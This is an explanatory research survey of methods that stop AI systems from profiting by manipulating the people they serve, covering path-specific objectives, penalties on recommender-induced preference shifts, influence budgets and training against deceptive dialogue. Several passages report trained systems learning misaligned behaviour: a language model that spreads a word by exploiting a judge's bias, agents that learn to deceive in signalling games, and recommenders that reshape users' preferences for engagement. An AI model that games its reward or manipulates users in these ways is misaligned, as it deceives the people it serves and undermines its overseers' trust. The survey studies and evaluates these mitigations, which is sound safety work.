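Chat assistants often learn from comparisons between two answers instead of numerical ratings. If a user's good mood would raise the ratings of both answers equally, it doesn't change which one the user prefers. Comparisons therefore already remove this shared effect, which is what decoupled approval cancels, but they don't remove influence tied to a particular answer.

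Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) studied a problem of that kind in *Alignment Tampering*. They trained a language model to answer prompts containing the words "can you" with either a good answer that mentioned "AI" or a poor one that didn't, about equally often. GPT-4.1 then ranked the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. In 41 per cent of the comparisons, the higher-ranked answer mentioned "AI" and the other didn't, while the reverse happened in 0.12 per cent. Training on these comparisons raised the share of answers that mentioned "AI" from about 19 per cent to nearly 100 per cent.

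When the judge, GPT-4.1, compared answers with otherwise similar content, it chose the one without "AI" 79 per cent of the time. The word spread because it appeared in better answers. The same thing happened with sexist claims and brand promotion. Four independent scoring models also scored answers without the word higher when the content was similar.

Decoupled approval would probably not prevent this. When the query is a good answer that mentions "AI", it deserves a high rating for its quality regardless of which answer the model gave, so training still reinforces the word along with the quality. Hahm and colleagues built the link between bias and quality into the model, and the bias didn't grow when they removed the link. Whether the link arises in ordinary training is an open question.

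They also tried three scoring methods designed to resist this kind of error. Two of them held the share of biased answers to 59 and 67 per cent, but the resulting models beat the original only 64 and 70 per cent of the time. With the third, the model won more than 90 per cent of comparisons, but nearly every answer was biased.

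## Can a system be trained to ignore gains that come through changed preferences?

Decoupled approval works when tampering raises every rating equally, but changing what a person likes raises some ratings and lowers others. Path-specific objectives are meant to cover this case too. The designer picks a part of the world that the system should not exploit, such as users' political views, and scores each action as if that part had developed without the action's influence. The system can still plan many steps ahead and is still rewarded for good recommendations, but not for gains that come through changed views.

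### Delicate state

Farquhar and colleagues, who proposed the method in 2022, call a part of the world *delicate* if it is both subtle (hard to write a reward for) and manipulable (deliberate influence on it can easily do harm). They call everything else robust, or ordinary, state.

A reward may be hard to write for several reasons. It may be wrong to rank people's political views at all, or the designers may not trust themselves to do it. A system that rewrites its own reward function may also remove the penalty for having rewritten it. Sometimes the law rules a reward out. For example, a trading system that pushes an asset's price towards a target may be committing market manipulation. Sometimes a division of roles gets in the way, as when judges have to apply the law without regard to the political consequences.

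A path-specific objective is meant to give the system no incentive either to change people's political views or to preserve them. Leaving those views out of the reward isn't enough, because the system is still rewarded for clicks, which depend on them.

### Counting only some of an action's effects

The method uses the path-specific effect, a tool from the study of causation that Pearl defined in 2001. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the underlying idea with a lecturer who is deciding whether to put a lecture online. The decision affects students' test results both directly and by changing attendance. To isolate the effect through attendance, one asks how students would do if the lecture stayed offline but attendance were what it would have been with the lecture online. To leave that effect out, one asks how they would do if the lecture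 were online but attendance were what it would have been with the lecture offline.

A path-specific objective treats delicate state the way the second question treats attendance. Let *a* be the action under consideration and *ā* a default action. Z(*a*) and Z(*ā*) are the courses the delicate state would take after each action. U(*a*, Z) is the total reward if the system takes *a* and then continues with the policy it expects to follow, while the delicate state follows course Z.

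Ordinary training maximizes the average of U(*a*, Z(*a*)). The path-specific objective is the average of

U(*a*, Z(*ā*)) − U(*ā*, Z(*ā*)).

The second term is the same for every *a*, so the system only needs to maximize the first. It gets credit for the action's effect on the ordinary state, calculated as if the delicate state had developed under the default action.

In Bob's case, the delicate state is his state of mind and the default action is to do nothing. If he starts unpersuaded, he stays unpersuaded under the default action, so every conspiracy video scores badly and the system doesn't show him any.

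Farquhar and colleagues prove that this objective removes the incentive to control the delicate state. They modify the causal influence diagram by removing the arrows from actions to the delicate state and from the ordinary state to the delicate state, at the present step and every later one. They remove the second set because influence can be indirect, for example when a recommendation leads someone to follow a columnist who then changes their views. Without these arrows, no path runs from the system's action through the delicate state to its reward, so by the path rule there can be no incentive to control that state. A policy that is optimal for the path-specific objective is optimal in this modified model.

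The arrows out of the delicate state stay. The system can therefore still observe people's views and respond to them.

### Three ways to set the baseline

The designer has to decide what "without the system's influence" means. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three kinds of baseline:

| Baseline | Assumed course of the delicate state | What the designer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Default policy | The course it would take if a trusted policy chose the actions | A good enough simulation of the whole system |
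| Natural trend | The course that a simple rule predicts from the present state | Knowledge of how the state usually changes |
| Frozen state | No change | A record of the state, and reason to expect little change |

They regard the default policy as the most principled option and the other two as heuristics. Whichever the designer chooses, the baseline must not depend on the action being scored or on anything that follows from it, or the incentive returns. It also shouldn't depend on the policy in training, because the standard convergence proofs would then no longer apply. If the designer uses the delicate state's actual course under the system's own policy as the baseline, the result is ordinary reinforcement learning.

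### Barging past a person to reach an ice cream

Farquhar and colleagues built a very small environment to show how the objective works. An agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round takes so long that the ice cream melts and the reward is small. The short way is fast, but a person is standing on it beside a river. The person's position is the delicate state, and the agent has three actions:

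| Action | If the person is on the path | If the person is in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | Reward 1, episode ends | Reward 1, episode ends |
| Take the short way | Nothing happens | Reward 10, episode ends |
| Barge | Person falls in the river, reward 0 | Nothing happens |

A standard agent barges and then takes the short way, for a total of 10. To measure how bad this is, the researchers calculated a corrected return, which subtracts 11 for barging. The agents never received this penalty in training. The standard agent's corrected return is −1.

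The path-specific agent uses a frozen baseline. It scores barging as if the person were still on the path afterwards, so the short way is still blocked and the plan scores 0. The long way scores 1, so the agent takes it.

In a second version, the agent takes a random action 10 per cent of the time, so it sometimes barges by accident. Once the person is in the river, the baseline for the next decision starts from that state, and the agent takes the short route.

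| Agent | Ordinary return | Corrected return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, 10% random actions | 1.43 | 0.9 |

Both figures in the last row fit an agent that barges by accident in about 5 per cent of episodes. When the agent barges by accident and then takes the short way, its ordinary return for that episode is 10 instead of 1, and its corrected return is −1 instead of 1. If it had taken the long way after an accident, its corrected return for that episode would have been −10, and the average corrected return would have been about 0.5.

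The path-specific agent's low ordinary return isn't a fault, since it could have earned the other 9 points only by pushing someone into a river. But the example is too simple to show what the method adds to short-sighted training. An agent with a horizon of one step would behave the same way, because taking the long way earns 1 point immediately and barging earns 0. The two methods would differ in a task where useful actions earn rewards much later through the ordinary state, because a path-specific agent could plan for those rewards and a myopic agent would miss them.

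The agent's ability to adapt is less attractive when the delicate state is a person's mind. Suppose someone else has already persuaded Bob. At each decision he really rates conspiracy content at 100 and inaction at −100, and the system's choice can't affect the state of mind assumed for later steps. The system therefore shows him another video at each step, whichever of the three baselines the designer has chosen, and this keeps him persuaded even though the system has no incentive to do so.

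This happens because the baseline restarts from Bob's actual state at every decision. A designer could instead run a do-nothing baseline once, from the start. The system would then show Bob one video, but from the second step it would be scored as if he had returned to his natural state. It would therefore stop, and he would in fact return to that state. The drawback is that the system would also ignore any real change of mind that the baseline didn't predict.

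### Protecting readers' interests on the news site

The larger test used the simulated news site that Krueger and colleagues built, where readers grow more interested in whatever they see. Farquhar and colleagues treated readers' interests as delicate state and their loyalty to the site as ordinary state. They thought a platform shouldn't try to change what people like but may win their loyalty with good service.

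Here, the incentive to change readers comes from population-based training, so the researchers applied the path-specific objective to the score used to choose which recommenders to copy. They scored each recommender on how well it would have done with readers whose interests had followed the baseline, rather than on how well it did with the readers it had changed.

They tried all three baselines:

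- For the default policy, they simulated how readers' interests would have developed if the site had recommended articles at random.
- For the natural trend, they assumed that each type of reader became slightly more interested in its favourite topic at every step.
- For the frozen state, they used the interests that readers had at the start.

Across 100 runs with different random seeds, readers' interests had drifted less by the end of training with each of the three baselines than with ordinary population-based training. The three gave similar results, with the random-policy baseline slightly ahead. Accuracy remained comparable, and the extra calculation added less than 15 per cent to training time. The researchers plot the drift as curves but give no percentage reduction, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

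Readers' interests still drifted, as they do in this simulator even when the recommendations are random. The path-specific objective removed only the drift that came from selecting recommenders because they had changed their readers' interests.

Drift in loyalty stayed much the same, as the researchers intended, because they hadn't treated loyalty as part of the delicate state. Krueger and colleagues had found that the site's audience typically shrank to a single type of user, and this version of the objective does nothing to discourage that. A news site could still gain by driving moderate readers away, as long as it didn't gain by changing the preferences of those who stayed. To prevent this, a designer would have to treat loyalty as delicate too, which would also remove the incentive to win it through good service.

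Working out what readers would have liked under another policy takes only a little extra computation, because the simulator contains the exact rule by which their interests change. A real platform would first have to learn that rule, and its users' starting interests, from data. Farquhar and colleagues list the difficulty of observing psychological states such as beliefs among the main obstacles.

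### Why the environment has to be stable

The drift that remained on the news site illustrates the method's main requirement, which is that the state be stable. Farquhar and colleagues call a state *stable* if actions that aren't aimed at it are unlikely to do harm. For example, a folder of code is both stable and manipulable if people must type a phrase before deleting it, because this protects against accidents but doesn't stop someone who wants the folder gone. Path-specific objectives suit such states because they remove the incentive for deliberate influence but do not prevent side effects.

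Kasirzadeh and Evans trained their polarizing recommender in an environment close to this. Its left-wing users changed only when they saw right-wing items, and a system that gained nothing from the change would have little incentive to show them many. A path-specific objective should therefore do well there. The news site is the opposite case, because giving readers what they like is enough to change them.

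Derek, the man who would hate being a poet, is also an unstable case. Under a path-specific objective, his assistant gains nothing from changing his preferences. But it still pushes him into poetry, because the score is calculated as if he will keep wanting it. This changes his preferences as a side effect.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) describes the same limit in terms of intention. It proposes, roughly, that an agent intends an outcome if it would have been just as happy with another action guaranteed to produce that outcome. Suppose a man burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys someone else's car. He intended to get the money, because he would have left the garage alone if the payment had been certain anyway. He didn't intend to destroy the car, because he would still have set the fire if the car had been certain to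 burn anyway.

Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend to affect a variable only if a path runs from its decision through that variable to its reward. The same rule governs incentives, so a system trained on a path-specific objective doesn't intend to change the delicate state. But some legal concepts of intent include side effects that are almost certain, and the man knew that the car would burn. A platform that knew its recommendations were narrowing people's interests would be in a similar position.

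Whether people's views are stable is an empirical question. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be relatively stable, because most people can think critically and already face influences from many directions. They don't test this, and they note that it would fail if the content a person finds most interesting also radicalizes them. They regard proving stability as an open problem. A single ordinary behaviour that damages a state is enough to show that the state is unstable, but no number of harmless behaviours can prove that it is stable.

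### Effects that no experiment can measure

The path-specific objective also usually can't be measured, even with unlimited experiments on real users. This happens when an action affects some part of the ordinary state that then affects the reward in two ways, one that should count and one that shouldn't.

Suppose a recommendation leads a reader to follow a columnist. Whom the reader follows is part of the ordinary state. The reader clicks more because the columns now appear in their feed. Following the columnist also slowly changes the reader's views, which leads to more clicks. The objective should count only the first gain. To calculate that gain, the designer needs to know how often the reader would click if they followed the columnist but held the views they would have had otherwise.

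A randomized trial can compare readers who got the recommendation with readers who didn't, but it can't produce a reader with the feed of one group and the views of the other. Farquhar and colleagues cite a 2005 theorem by Avin, Shpitser and Pearl to show that experiments can't identify the effect in such cases, except when the effect covers only one step. Researchers can calculate the effect in a simulation by adding assumptions about how the two imagined situations are related, and can sometimes bound it with milder assumptions.

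If the designers misjudge what the reader's views would have been, the system may recommend the wrong articles. It still gains nothing by changing the reader's views, as long as the estimate doesn't depend on what the system did.

### Are earlier remedies special cases?

Farquhar and colleagues argue that several earlier proposals are path-specific objectives, although their inventors may describe them differently. Each one identifies a delicate state and replaces that state's actual course with a baseline. The argument is more convincing for some proposals than for others.

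*Current-reward-function optimization* judges future results by the reward function in force now. When the agent ignores future changes to its reward function, this closely resembles using a frozen baseline with the reward function as the delicate state. The resemblance fails when the agent takes those changes into account, because it then has a reason to protect its present reward function. A path-specific objective would remove that reason.

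The more general, path-specific objective also removes an incentive that the original created. Scoring by a man's initial preferences gave a system a reason to make him anxious about dehydration, because raising his target intake led him to drink the amount he originally wanted. In a path-specific objective, the baseline target determines both how much he drinks and how he rates it, so raising his real target adds nothing to the score. This method also avoids an assumption that Everitt, Hutter and colleagues needed in their work on reward tampering, that the reward function doesn't directly affect the rest of the world.

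*Counterfactual reward functions*, from the same work on reward tampering, use the reward function the user would have provided if the agent had followed a different, fixed policy. This is almost by definition a default-policy baseline. Taylor's 2016 proposal to maximize a quantity while ignoring effects through a chosen channel is also a close match. It mostly concerns single decisions, and the path-specific version extends it to many steps.

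Farquhar and colleagues interpret *decoupled approval* as using a default-policy baseline, with the agent's own policy as the default. That describes the algorithm, but it goes against their advice that the baseline shouldn't depend on the policy in training. This dependence also explains why the method fails when tampering raises only its own rating and the agent tampers often, since the baseline then includes too much tampering. With an honest default policy, tampering would always have received its true rating.

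*Context swapping* fits this approach least well. Farquhar and colleagues call it a restricted version of a default-policy baseline, because each learner meets users whom other learners have influenced. But it only weakens the incentive to change preferences, and the groups diverge instead of starting from the same point at each decision.

The remaining proposal is a *frozen preference model*. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues suggested rewarding a recommender for the clicks that a separately trained model of the user predicts, instead of real clicks. Changing the user's opinions then doesn't affect the reward, but showing content that the model predicts the user will click still does. Farquhar and colleagues treat this as a frozen baseline.

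*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) points out that a recommender trained on a model's predictions of clicks can still learn to favour posts that change users' opinions, depending on where the model comes from. Platforms commonly train such models on records of past clicks. If some posts got clicks by changing readers' opinions, the model will predict more clicks for posts of that kind. The recommender then learns to favour those posts because they worked on earlier users, even though it never gains from changing the present user.

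Kenton and colleagues propose a test for whether a recommender's influence on people's opinions is directed at a goal. It is if the recommender would end up with a different policy when people reacted differently to what they read and the whole process, including the training of the click model, were repeated. By this test, a recommender scored by a model built from past clicks can have goal-directed influence even though its diagram shows no path through the user's opinions. They think Everitt and colleagues probably had a different kind of model in mind, one that predicts clicks from the user's opinions before the recommendation. But the same diagram fits both models, and they conclude that this casts doubt on reading incentives off such graphs, including in the analysis behind path-specific objectives. They propose adding the rules that determine each variable to the graph, which shows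 the difference between the two models.

The news-site experiment avoided this problem because the simulator supplied readers' original interests directly. A platform that had to estimate those interests from its own records would face the full problem.

Farquhar and colleagues group these remedies differently in their later work on MONA. They describe the frozen preference model as a special case of MONA, with the environment's own reward removed and only the approval left. Both descriptions can be right, since the recommender is scored on a prediction that its later effects on the user can't change.

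### When influence is the whole task

Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) later applied path-specific objectives to deception in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*. They trained agents to play two small games in which one player sends a signal and the other responds to it.

In the first game, the signaller is strong 90 per cent of the time and weak otherwise, and only the signaller knows which. It chooses whether to defend or retreat. The other player sees this choice and decides whether to attack, which is worth doing only against a weak signaller. The signaller earns 2 if it isn't attacked, plus 1 if it defends when strong or retreats when weak.

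If the signaller always defends, the other player never attacks, and the signaller averages 2.9 points per game. If it honestly retreats when weak, it gets attacked when it retreats and averages 2.8. Ordinary training produced the deceptive policy of always defending. The path-specific agent's training left out the effect of its signal on the other player's decision, so the agent could only pursue the point for choosing the signal that suits its type, and it learned the honest policy.

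In the second game, the signaller sees a number from 0 to 2 and the other player bets on what it is. The signaller earns points when the bet is right, but one time in ten it can earn more by making the other player bet on the wrong number. Every point comes through the other player's decision, so with that path removed, all policies score the same and the path-specific agent learned nothing, not even to report the number truthfully.

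Sahbane and colleagues had better results with a *shield*, which starts from a policy known to be safe and replaces it only with a better policy that passes a check for deception. The shielded agent learned the best honest policy in both games. The check goes through every possible situation, which is easy in a game with only a handful but may be intractable in realistic problems. Both games also last a single move, and the other player's policy is fixed.

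The failure in the second game matters for assistants because teaching, advising and persuading by good argument all work by changing what a person believes. An objective that ignores every gain made through the user's beliefs would remove the reward for these too. Some recommenders have a similar problem. In an example from Ward and colleagues, a user who likes either comedy or drama will watch whatever matches their taste, but will also watch anything addictive. The system earns 1 point if the user watches, so matching their taste and showing addictive content do equally well. Both strategies work through the user's decision to watch, so protecting that decision would leave the recommender with nothing to learn. Protecting the user's tastes would make no difference, because addictive content gets watched without changing them.

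## Does penalizing estimated preference shifts work, and how much engagement does it cost?

To apply a path-specific objective, a real platform would first have to learn how its users' preferences change. In their 2022 study, Carroll and colleagues tried to learn this from a platform's existing records of what it showed each user and what the user chose. They then penalized a recommender for moving users away from preferences the researchers considered safe. The recommender is still rewarded for engagement that comes from changed preferences, so the penalty has to outweigh that reward, whereas a path-specific objective removes the reward.

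### Predicting what a recommender would do to its users

The method estimates a new recommender's effects before anyone deploys it:

1. The designer collects past *slates*, the lists of items that earlier recommenders offered, along with the item each user chose.
2. A model learns to predict each choice from the user's history. It first estimates how likely the user is to hold various preferences, and a fixed choice rule turns that estimate into predicted choices.
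3. The new recommender offers a slate to a simulated user, and the model draws a choice. Both join the user's history, and the cycle repeats.
4. The average of many such runs is the estimate of how users' preferences would develop.

The choice rule gives the probability that a user with preferences *u* picks item *x*. It is proportional to

(share of *x* in the slate) × e^(β *x*·*u*),

where *x*·*u* is the item's value to the user, which counts as engagement, and β measures how consistently the user picks what they like. The designer has to assume this rule because the records show only choices. Someone who often picks sport may love it and choose carelessly, or like it slightly and choose carefully. The method doesn't assume a rule for how preferences change, which earlier simulation studies had written by hand.

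Another problem is that earlier recommenders have already influenced existing users. A second network therefore estimates a user's initial preferences from their later choices. A third network simulates how those preferences would have developed under a different recommender.

### Safe shifts

Carroll and colleagues identify *safe shifts*, ways preferences could develop without causing much concern, and treat departures from them as suspect. They don't try to define a good change of preferences. One safe shift is for preferences to stay as they started. Using only that one would encourage lock-in, so they add *natural preference shifts*, the changes that would occur if the user received random recommendations. Ideally they would use the preferences of someone who could see all content and decide freely what to attend to, but nobody can collect data on such a person. Random recommendations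 at least stop the recommender from choosing what to promote.

Let *u*ₜ be the user's preferences at step *t* under the new recommender, *v*ₜ the preferences they would have had under a safe shift, and *x*ₜ the item they choose. The distance between the two courses is the expected value of

D = Σ (*x*ₜ·*u*ₜ − *x*ₜ·*v*ₜ).

It is large when users like what they choose but would have disliked it if their preferences had followed the safe course. The recommender maximizes engagement minus two weighted distances, D₀ from the initial preferences *u*₀ and Dₙ from the natural preferences *n*ₜ:

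Σ *x*ₜ·*u*ₜ − ν₁D₀ − ν₂Dₙ.

Multiplied out, the score for each step is

(1 − ν₁ − ν₂) *x*ₜ·*u*ₜ + ν₁ *x*ₜ·*u*₀ + ν₂ *x*ₜ·*n*ₜ.

In the experiments, the three terms had equal weight, which corresponds to setting ν₁ and ν₂ to one third each. The penalty therefore amounts to rating every chosen item three times and adding the ratings.

In the simulation, items and preferences are directions on a circle. An item's value is the cosine of the angle between the item and the user's preference, so it is 1 for a perfect match and −1 for opposite directions. Suppose a user starts at 130° and would drift to 80° under random recommendations. One recommender moves the user to 270° and shows an item at 270°, while another lets the user drift to 80° and shows an item at 110°.

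| Preferences used to rate the item | User at 270°, item at 270° | User at 80°, item at 110° |
|---|---|---|
| Held now | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Initial (130°) | −0.8 | 0.9 |
| Natural (80°) | −1.0 | 0.9 |
| Sum | −0.8 | 2.7 |

By engagement alone the first recommender does slightly better, but by the sum it does much worse.

The distance can miss a change in preferences because it compares only ratings. Users at 130° and 230° would both give an item at 180° a rating of 0.64, so a recommender that moved someone from 130° to 230° while showing such items would incur no penalty for departing from their initial preferences.

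### Users who are worth more at 270 degrees

The simulated users' preferences start around 130° on a circle, with a standard deviation of 20°, and the available content is spread evenly around the circle. The recommender chooses among six slates, each a mix of content centred on a different direction.

Preferences change by a rule adapted from the economist Douglas Bernheim and colleagues, who theorize that people partly choose their own preferences. A user expects future slates to resemble the current one, but with its most common items even more common. The user tends to adopt preferences that would make those slates more enjoyable, but also gives weight to their present preferences.

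Users also choose more consistently in some parts of the circle than in others. The consistency parameter β is 1 at 80° and 4 at 270°. With an even mix of content, the choice rule gives an average engagement per step of about 0.45 for a user at 80° and 0.86 for a user at 270°. A recommender can therefore nearly double its engagement by moving users from 80° to 270°, without showing them better content. Under random recommendations, users mostly drift towards 80°.

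The model was a small transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, with two layers. It was trained on 7,500 simulated histories of ten steps each and checked on another 2,500, and it never received the true preferences. In half of all the histories, the recommender picked slates at random, each concentrated on one kind of content. In the other half, it offered an even mix 80 per cent of the time and a concentrated slate otherwise.

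These data suit the method unusually well because an even mix is also the random recommendation that defines natural shifts. A platform with records only from recommenders optimized for clicks would have to extrapolate much further to estimate natural shifts.

### What the penalty cost

Carroll and colleagues first used the simulator's true rules for both training and evaluation, to separate the effect of the penalty from errors in the model. They trained a myopic and a long-horizon recommender, each with and without the penalty. The table gives total scores, averaged over 1,000 simulated histories.

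| Recommender | Engagement | Score under initial preferences | Score under natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon recommender pushed users' preferences far from where they started and concentrated them in one region of the circle. Users' choices there had negative value when judged by their initial or natural preferences. The myopic recommender had a similar but much weaker effect. With the penalty, the long-horizon recommender kept users' preferences closer to both their initial and natural preferences.

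The penalty cut the long-horizon recommender's engagement by about 30 per cent, from 7.49 to 5.28. That is about 8 per cent below the engagement of the unpenalized myopic recommender, which optimizes only the next click. The researchers describe the loss as slight, which fits the second comparison better than the first. Which comparison matters depends on the recommender a platform would otherwise use, though much of the engagement lost in the first probably came from making users more predictable.

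The penalty raised the myopic recommender's engagement from 5.71 to 6.20, even though it gives engagement less weight. This may be because a myopic recommender maximizes engagement at each step separately, while the table gives total engagement. An item that gets slightly less engagement now may leave users with preferences that make later items more engaging, and the penalty could favour such items by accident. The researchers call the penalized myopic behaviour somewhat arbitrary and don't explain the gain. Chance differences among simulated users can't account for the gain, since the standard errors are below 0.1, but these errors don't cover differences between training runs.

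The penalty also worked better with a long horizon. Under initial preferences, the penalized myopic recommender scored 3.61 and the long-horizon one scored 6.21. A myopic recommender looks only one step ahead, so it can choose items that score well under the safe preferences now, but it can't plan to keep users from drifting away from those preferences.

### Training on the model's predictions

A real platform wouldn't know the true rules, so the researchers also trained long-horizon recommenders on users simulated by the learned model and used that model to estimate the summed scores.

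| Long-horizon recommender | True sum | Model's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on true rules, no penalty | 6.33 | 8.91 |
| Trained on true rules, penalty | 16.05 | 14.87 |
| Trained on the model, no penalty | 3.36 | 7.17 |
| Trained on the model, penalty | 15.52 | 15.15 |

Training on the model worked almost as well as training on the true rules. The penalized recommender's true sum was 15.52, 3 per cent lower. Its engagement was 5.48, about 14 per cent below the 6.40 of the unpenalized recommender trained the same way.

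The model's estimates ranked both penalized recommenders well above both unpenalized ones, but reversed the order of the two penalized ones. The model also overrated the unpenalized recommenders, giving one a score 41 per cent too high and the other more than double its true score. The errors were worst for natural preferences, where the unpenalized recommenders' true scores were −1.09 and −1.83 but the model estimated 2.05 and 1.48. A designer could have used the estimates to choose correctly between a penalized and an unpenalized recommender, but approving every recommender with a positive estimated score would have meant approving all four.

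One likely source of error is the network that estimates what users would have wanted under a different recommender. In separate tests, it did somewhat worse than the networks for the other prediction tasks.

Carroll and colleagues also gave the model a wrong choice rule, in which β varied around the circle differently from the truth. Its predictions of users' preferences stayed close to the best possible with full knowledge of the rules, but they got worse as the choice rule became less accurate. A platform could partly detect this problem, because a less accurate rule also predicts choices less well, and the platform can observe choices. The test did not include recommenders trained with the wrong rule.

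### Judging a recommender by its own objective

The penalized recommender's sum of 16.05 is weaker evidence than it looks, because training maximized that same sum. The researchers consider the sum a better proxy for real value than any of its three parts, but its rise from 6.33 to 16.05 mainly shows that training could optimize it and doesn't establish that users were better off. The plots of users' true preferences are more informative, because they show directly that users stayed closer to the safe courses. A stricter test would train a recommender against one safe course and judge it by another, or by a measure of welfare not used in training.

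The researchers also chose a setting in which a long-horizon recommender would act on its incentive to manipulate. The experiment therefore tests whether a penalty can suppress manipulation when it occurs, but does not measure how often it occurs in other settings.

### When the natural course is not a good one

Random recommendations also change people, so preferences that develop under them aren't necessarily safe. Bob, from the conspiracy example, would see conspiracy content about half the time under a random recommender, and so would spend about half his time as a conspiracy theorist. On average, his natural preferences would rate conspiracy content at 0 (halfway between −100 and 100) and inaction at −45 (halfway between 10 and −100). With equal weights, the long-run scores per step are:

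| Preferences used for scoring | Constant conspiracy content | Constant inaction |
|---|---|---|
| Held at the time | 100 | 10 |
| Initial | −100 | 10 |
| Natural, under random recommendations | 0 | −45 |
| Sum | 0 | −25 |

Converting Bob is costly at first, but in an interaction of ten or more steps it is the penalized system's best policy. If the baseline were inaction instead, his natural preferences would match his initial ones. The sums would be −100 for converting him and 30 for leaving him alone, so the system would leave him alone. But if the converted Bob rated conspiracy content above 230 instead of at 100, his ratings would outweigh the negative ratings under his initial and natural preferences over a long enough interaction, and the system would convert him.

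Carroll and colleagues (2024) criticize natural baselines, even when the baseline is inaction. A person's preferences can develop badly without a machine's influence, and a system judged against that development won't help the person do better. For example, if Diana were left alone on her couch, she would stay tired and keep disliking nudges, so the AI trainer would never nudge her.

A natural baseline can also favour harmful influence. Left alone, Derek would keep wanting to be a poet, and users who saw only news would keep trusting the platform. Their natural preferences therefore favour poetry and clickbait, just as their initial ones do.

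### Why a strict limit can leave only inaction

A designer could instead forbid influence altogether and let the system maximize real-time satisfaction within that limit. In the version that Carroll and colleagues analyse, each possible sequence of preferences must be exactly as likely under the system's policy π as under inaction:

P(θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_H−1 | π) = P(θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_H−1 | inaction).

Inaction always satisfies this rule, and often nothing else does. Showing Bob a conspiracy video changes his state of mind at the next step, nudging Diana changes hers, and encouraging Derek eventually changes his. Each of these actions is the system's only alternative to doing nothing, and the rule excludes it whether the change is good or bad. The same is true of the system in the example of the man with the water target. In the clickbait example, the rule allows only news, which the researchers treat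 as the default content. A system can be useful under this rule only if it can help people without changing their preferences.

The penalty in the 2022 study is looser because it discourages departures from the safe courses but doesn't forbid them. A recommender can still change someone's preferences if the ratings of what it shows outweigh the penalty.

The 2024 paper also proposes a rule, called ParetoUD, that allows influence when every version of the person would accept it. A policy qualifies if, for every set of preferences θ that the user could come to hold,

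expected total score of the policy under θ ≥ expected total score of inaction under θ.

The designer then picks a qualifying policy such that no other qualifying policy is better for one version of the person without being worse for another. An AI tutor might qualify if its students, both before and after the course, would prefer having it to not having it. But the original Bob rates every conspiracy video below inaction, and the tired Diana rates every nudge below it, so again only inaction qualifies. Carroll and colleagues suggest that when nothing else qualifies, designers may need to ask whether to build the system at all.

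Inaction can be hard to define. A chat assistant can decline to reply, but a recommender has to show something, and any default selection favours some content. The 2022 study used random slates as one attempt at a neutral default.

### An influence budget

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that ParetoUD would often recommend doing nothing, and they propose to allow a limited amount of influence. The designer chooses a baseline policy for comparison. At each step *t*, Δ(*t*) is the distance between the average preferences that users would hold under the system and under the baseline. The system may pursue users' well-being as long as

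Σ Δ(*t*) ≤ B, and Δ(*t*) ≤ δ at every step.

B is the total *influence budget* and δ is the cap for each step. Unlike a penalty, which enough extra engagement can always outweigh, a budget limits influence however much engagement is gained. The baseline can vary with the setting. For an AI tutor, it might be a human tutor, so that changes any good teacher would cause don't count against the budget.

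Kanwal and Tran report no experiments on their proposal and leave open how to measure the distance, how large the budget should be and which baseline to use. The formulas also create some difficulties. Because Δ(*t*) measures how far preferences are from the baseline at step *t*, a shift of 1 unit that lasts ten steps uses 10 units of the budget, while one that fades after a single step uses 1. The cap is meant to limit the speed of change, but it limits the distance from the baseline, so a system could move preferences the full allowed distance in the first step and keep them there.

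Opposite changes can also cancel out, because the formula compares averages. If a platform calculated Δ(*t*) for all its users together, Kasirzadeh and Evans's polarizing recommender might use almost none of its budget, because it pushed left-wing and right-wing users in opposite directions. Calculating it for each user separately would avoid this.

Enforcing a budget also requires more accurate estimates than choosing between two recommenders does. With errors as large as those of the learned model in the 2022 study, a recommender could exceed its budget without anyone noticing.

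Kanwal and Tran accept that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when people are already on a harmful course, as in addiction. A tight budget for preference shifts would then restrict a system that could help them.

### Penalizing false beliefs

False beliefs are easier to penalize than changed preferences because they can be measured against the facts rather than against what would have happened without the system. Kanwal and Tran propose a separate rule that a system should not, on average, increase the factual errors behind people's preferences. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, trained a language model with a similar aim.

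The model plays a seller who wants a buyer to come to a house showing. The house has a garage and a basement, but it is small, has no backyard and stands in a noisy neighbourhood. Another language model plays the buyer and has no instructions to suspect deception. To score the conversation, a language model estimates which of the five features the buyer believes in before and after it. *Belief misalignment* is then

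(wrong beliefs at the end − wrong beliefs at the start) / number of messages from the seller.

If the buyer starts with one wrong belief and has four after six messages, the result is 3/6, or 0.5. The result falls if the seller corrects a mistake, so this measure rewards corrections, which a penalty on every change would discourage. It can rise when a seller misleads through selective emphasis without stating anything false, but not when a seller only leaves an existing false belief uncorrected.

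To check the measure, Abdulhai and colleagues had 20 people rate how deceptive the dialogue was in 60 examples from this task and three others. Belief misalignment correlated with their ratings at 0.79, the highest of the five measures tested. The other four had correlations from 0.58 to 0.74.

They then trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 9,700 dialogue pairs from the house task and tested it on 2,400 others. The table gives the main results, with belief misalignment rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

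| Model | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Llama before further training | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Standard instruction-tuned Llama | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Supervised training on filtered data | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Reinforcement learning against misalignment, REINFORCE | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| Reinforcement learning against misalignment, PPO | 0.40 | 0.11 |

PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that Carroll and colleagues had used for their recommenders, reduced misalignment the most, by 78 per cent compared with the instruction-tuned model. That percentage depends on how the scale is set, because the unscaled measure can be negative, so the ranking of the models is more meaningful.

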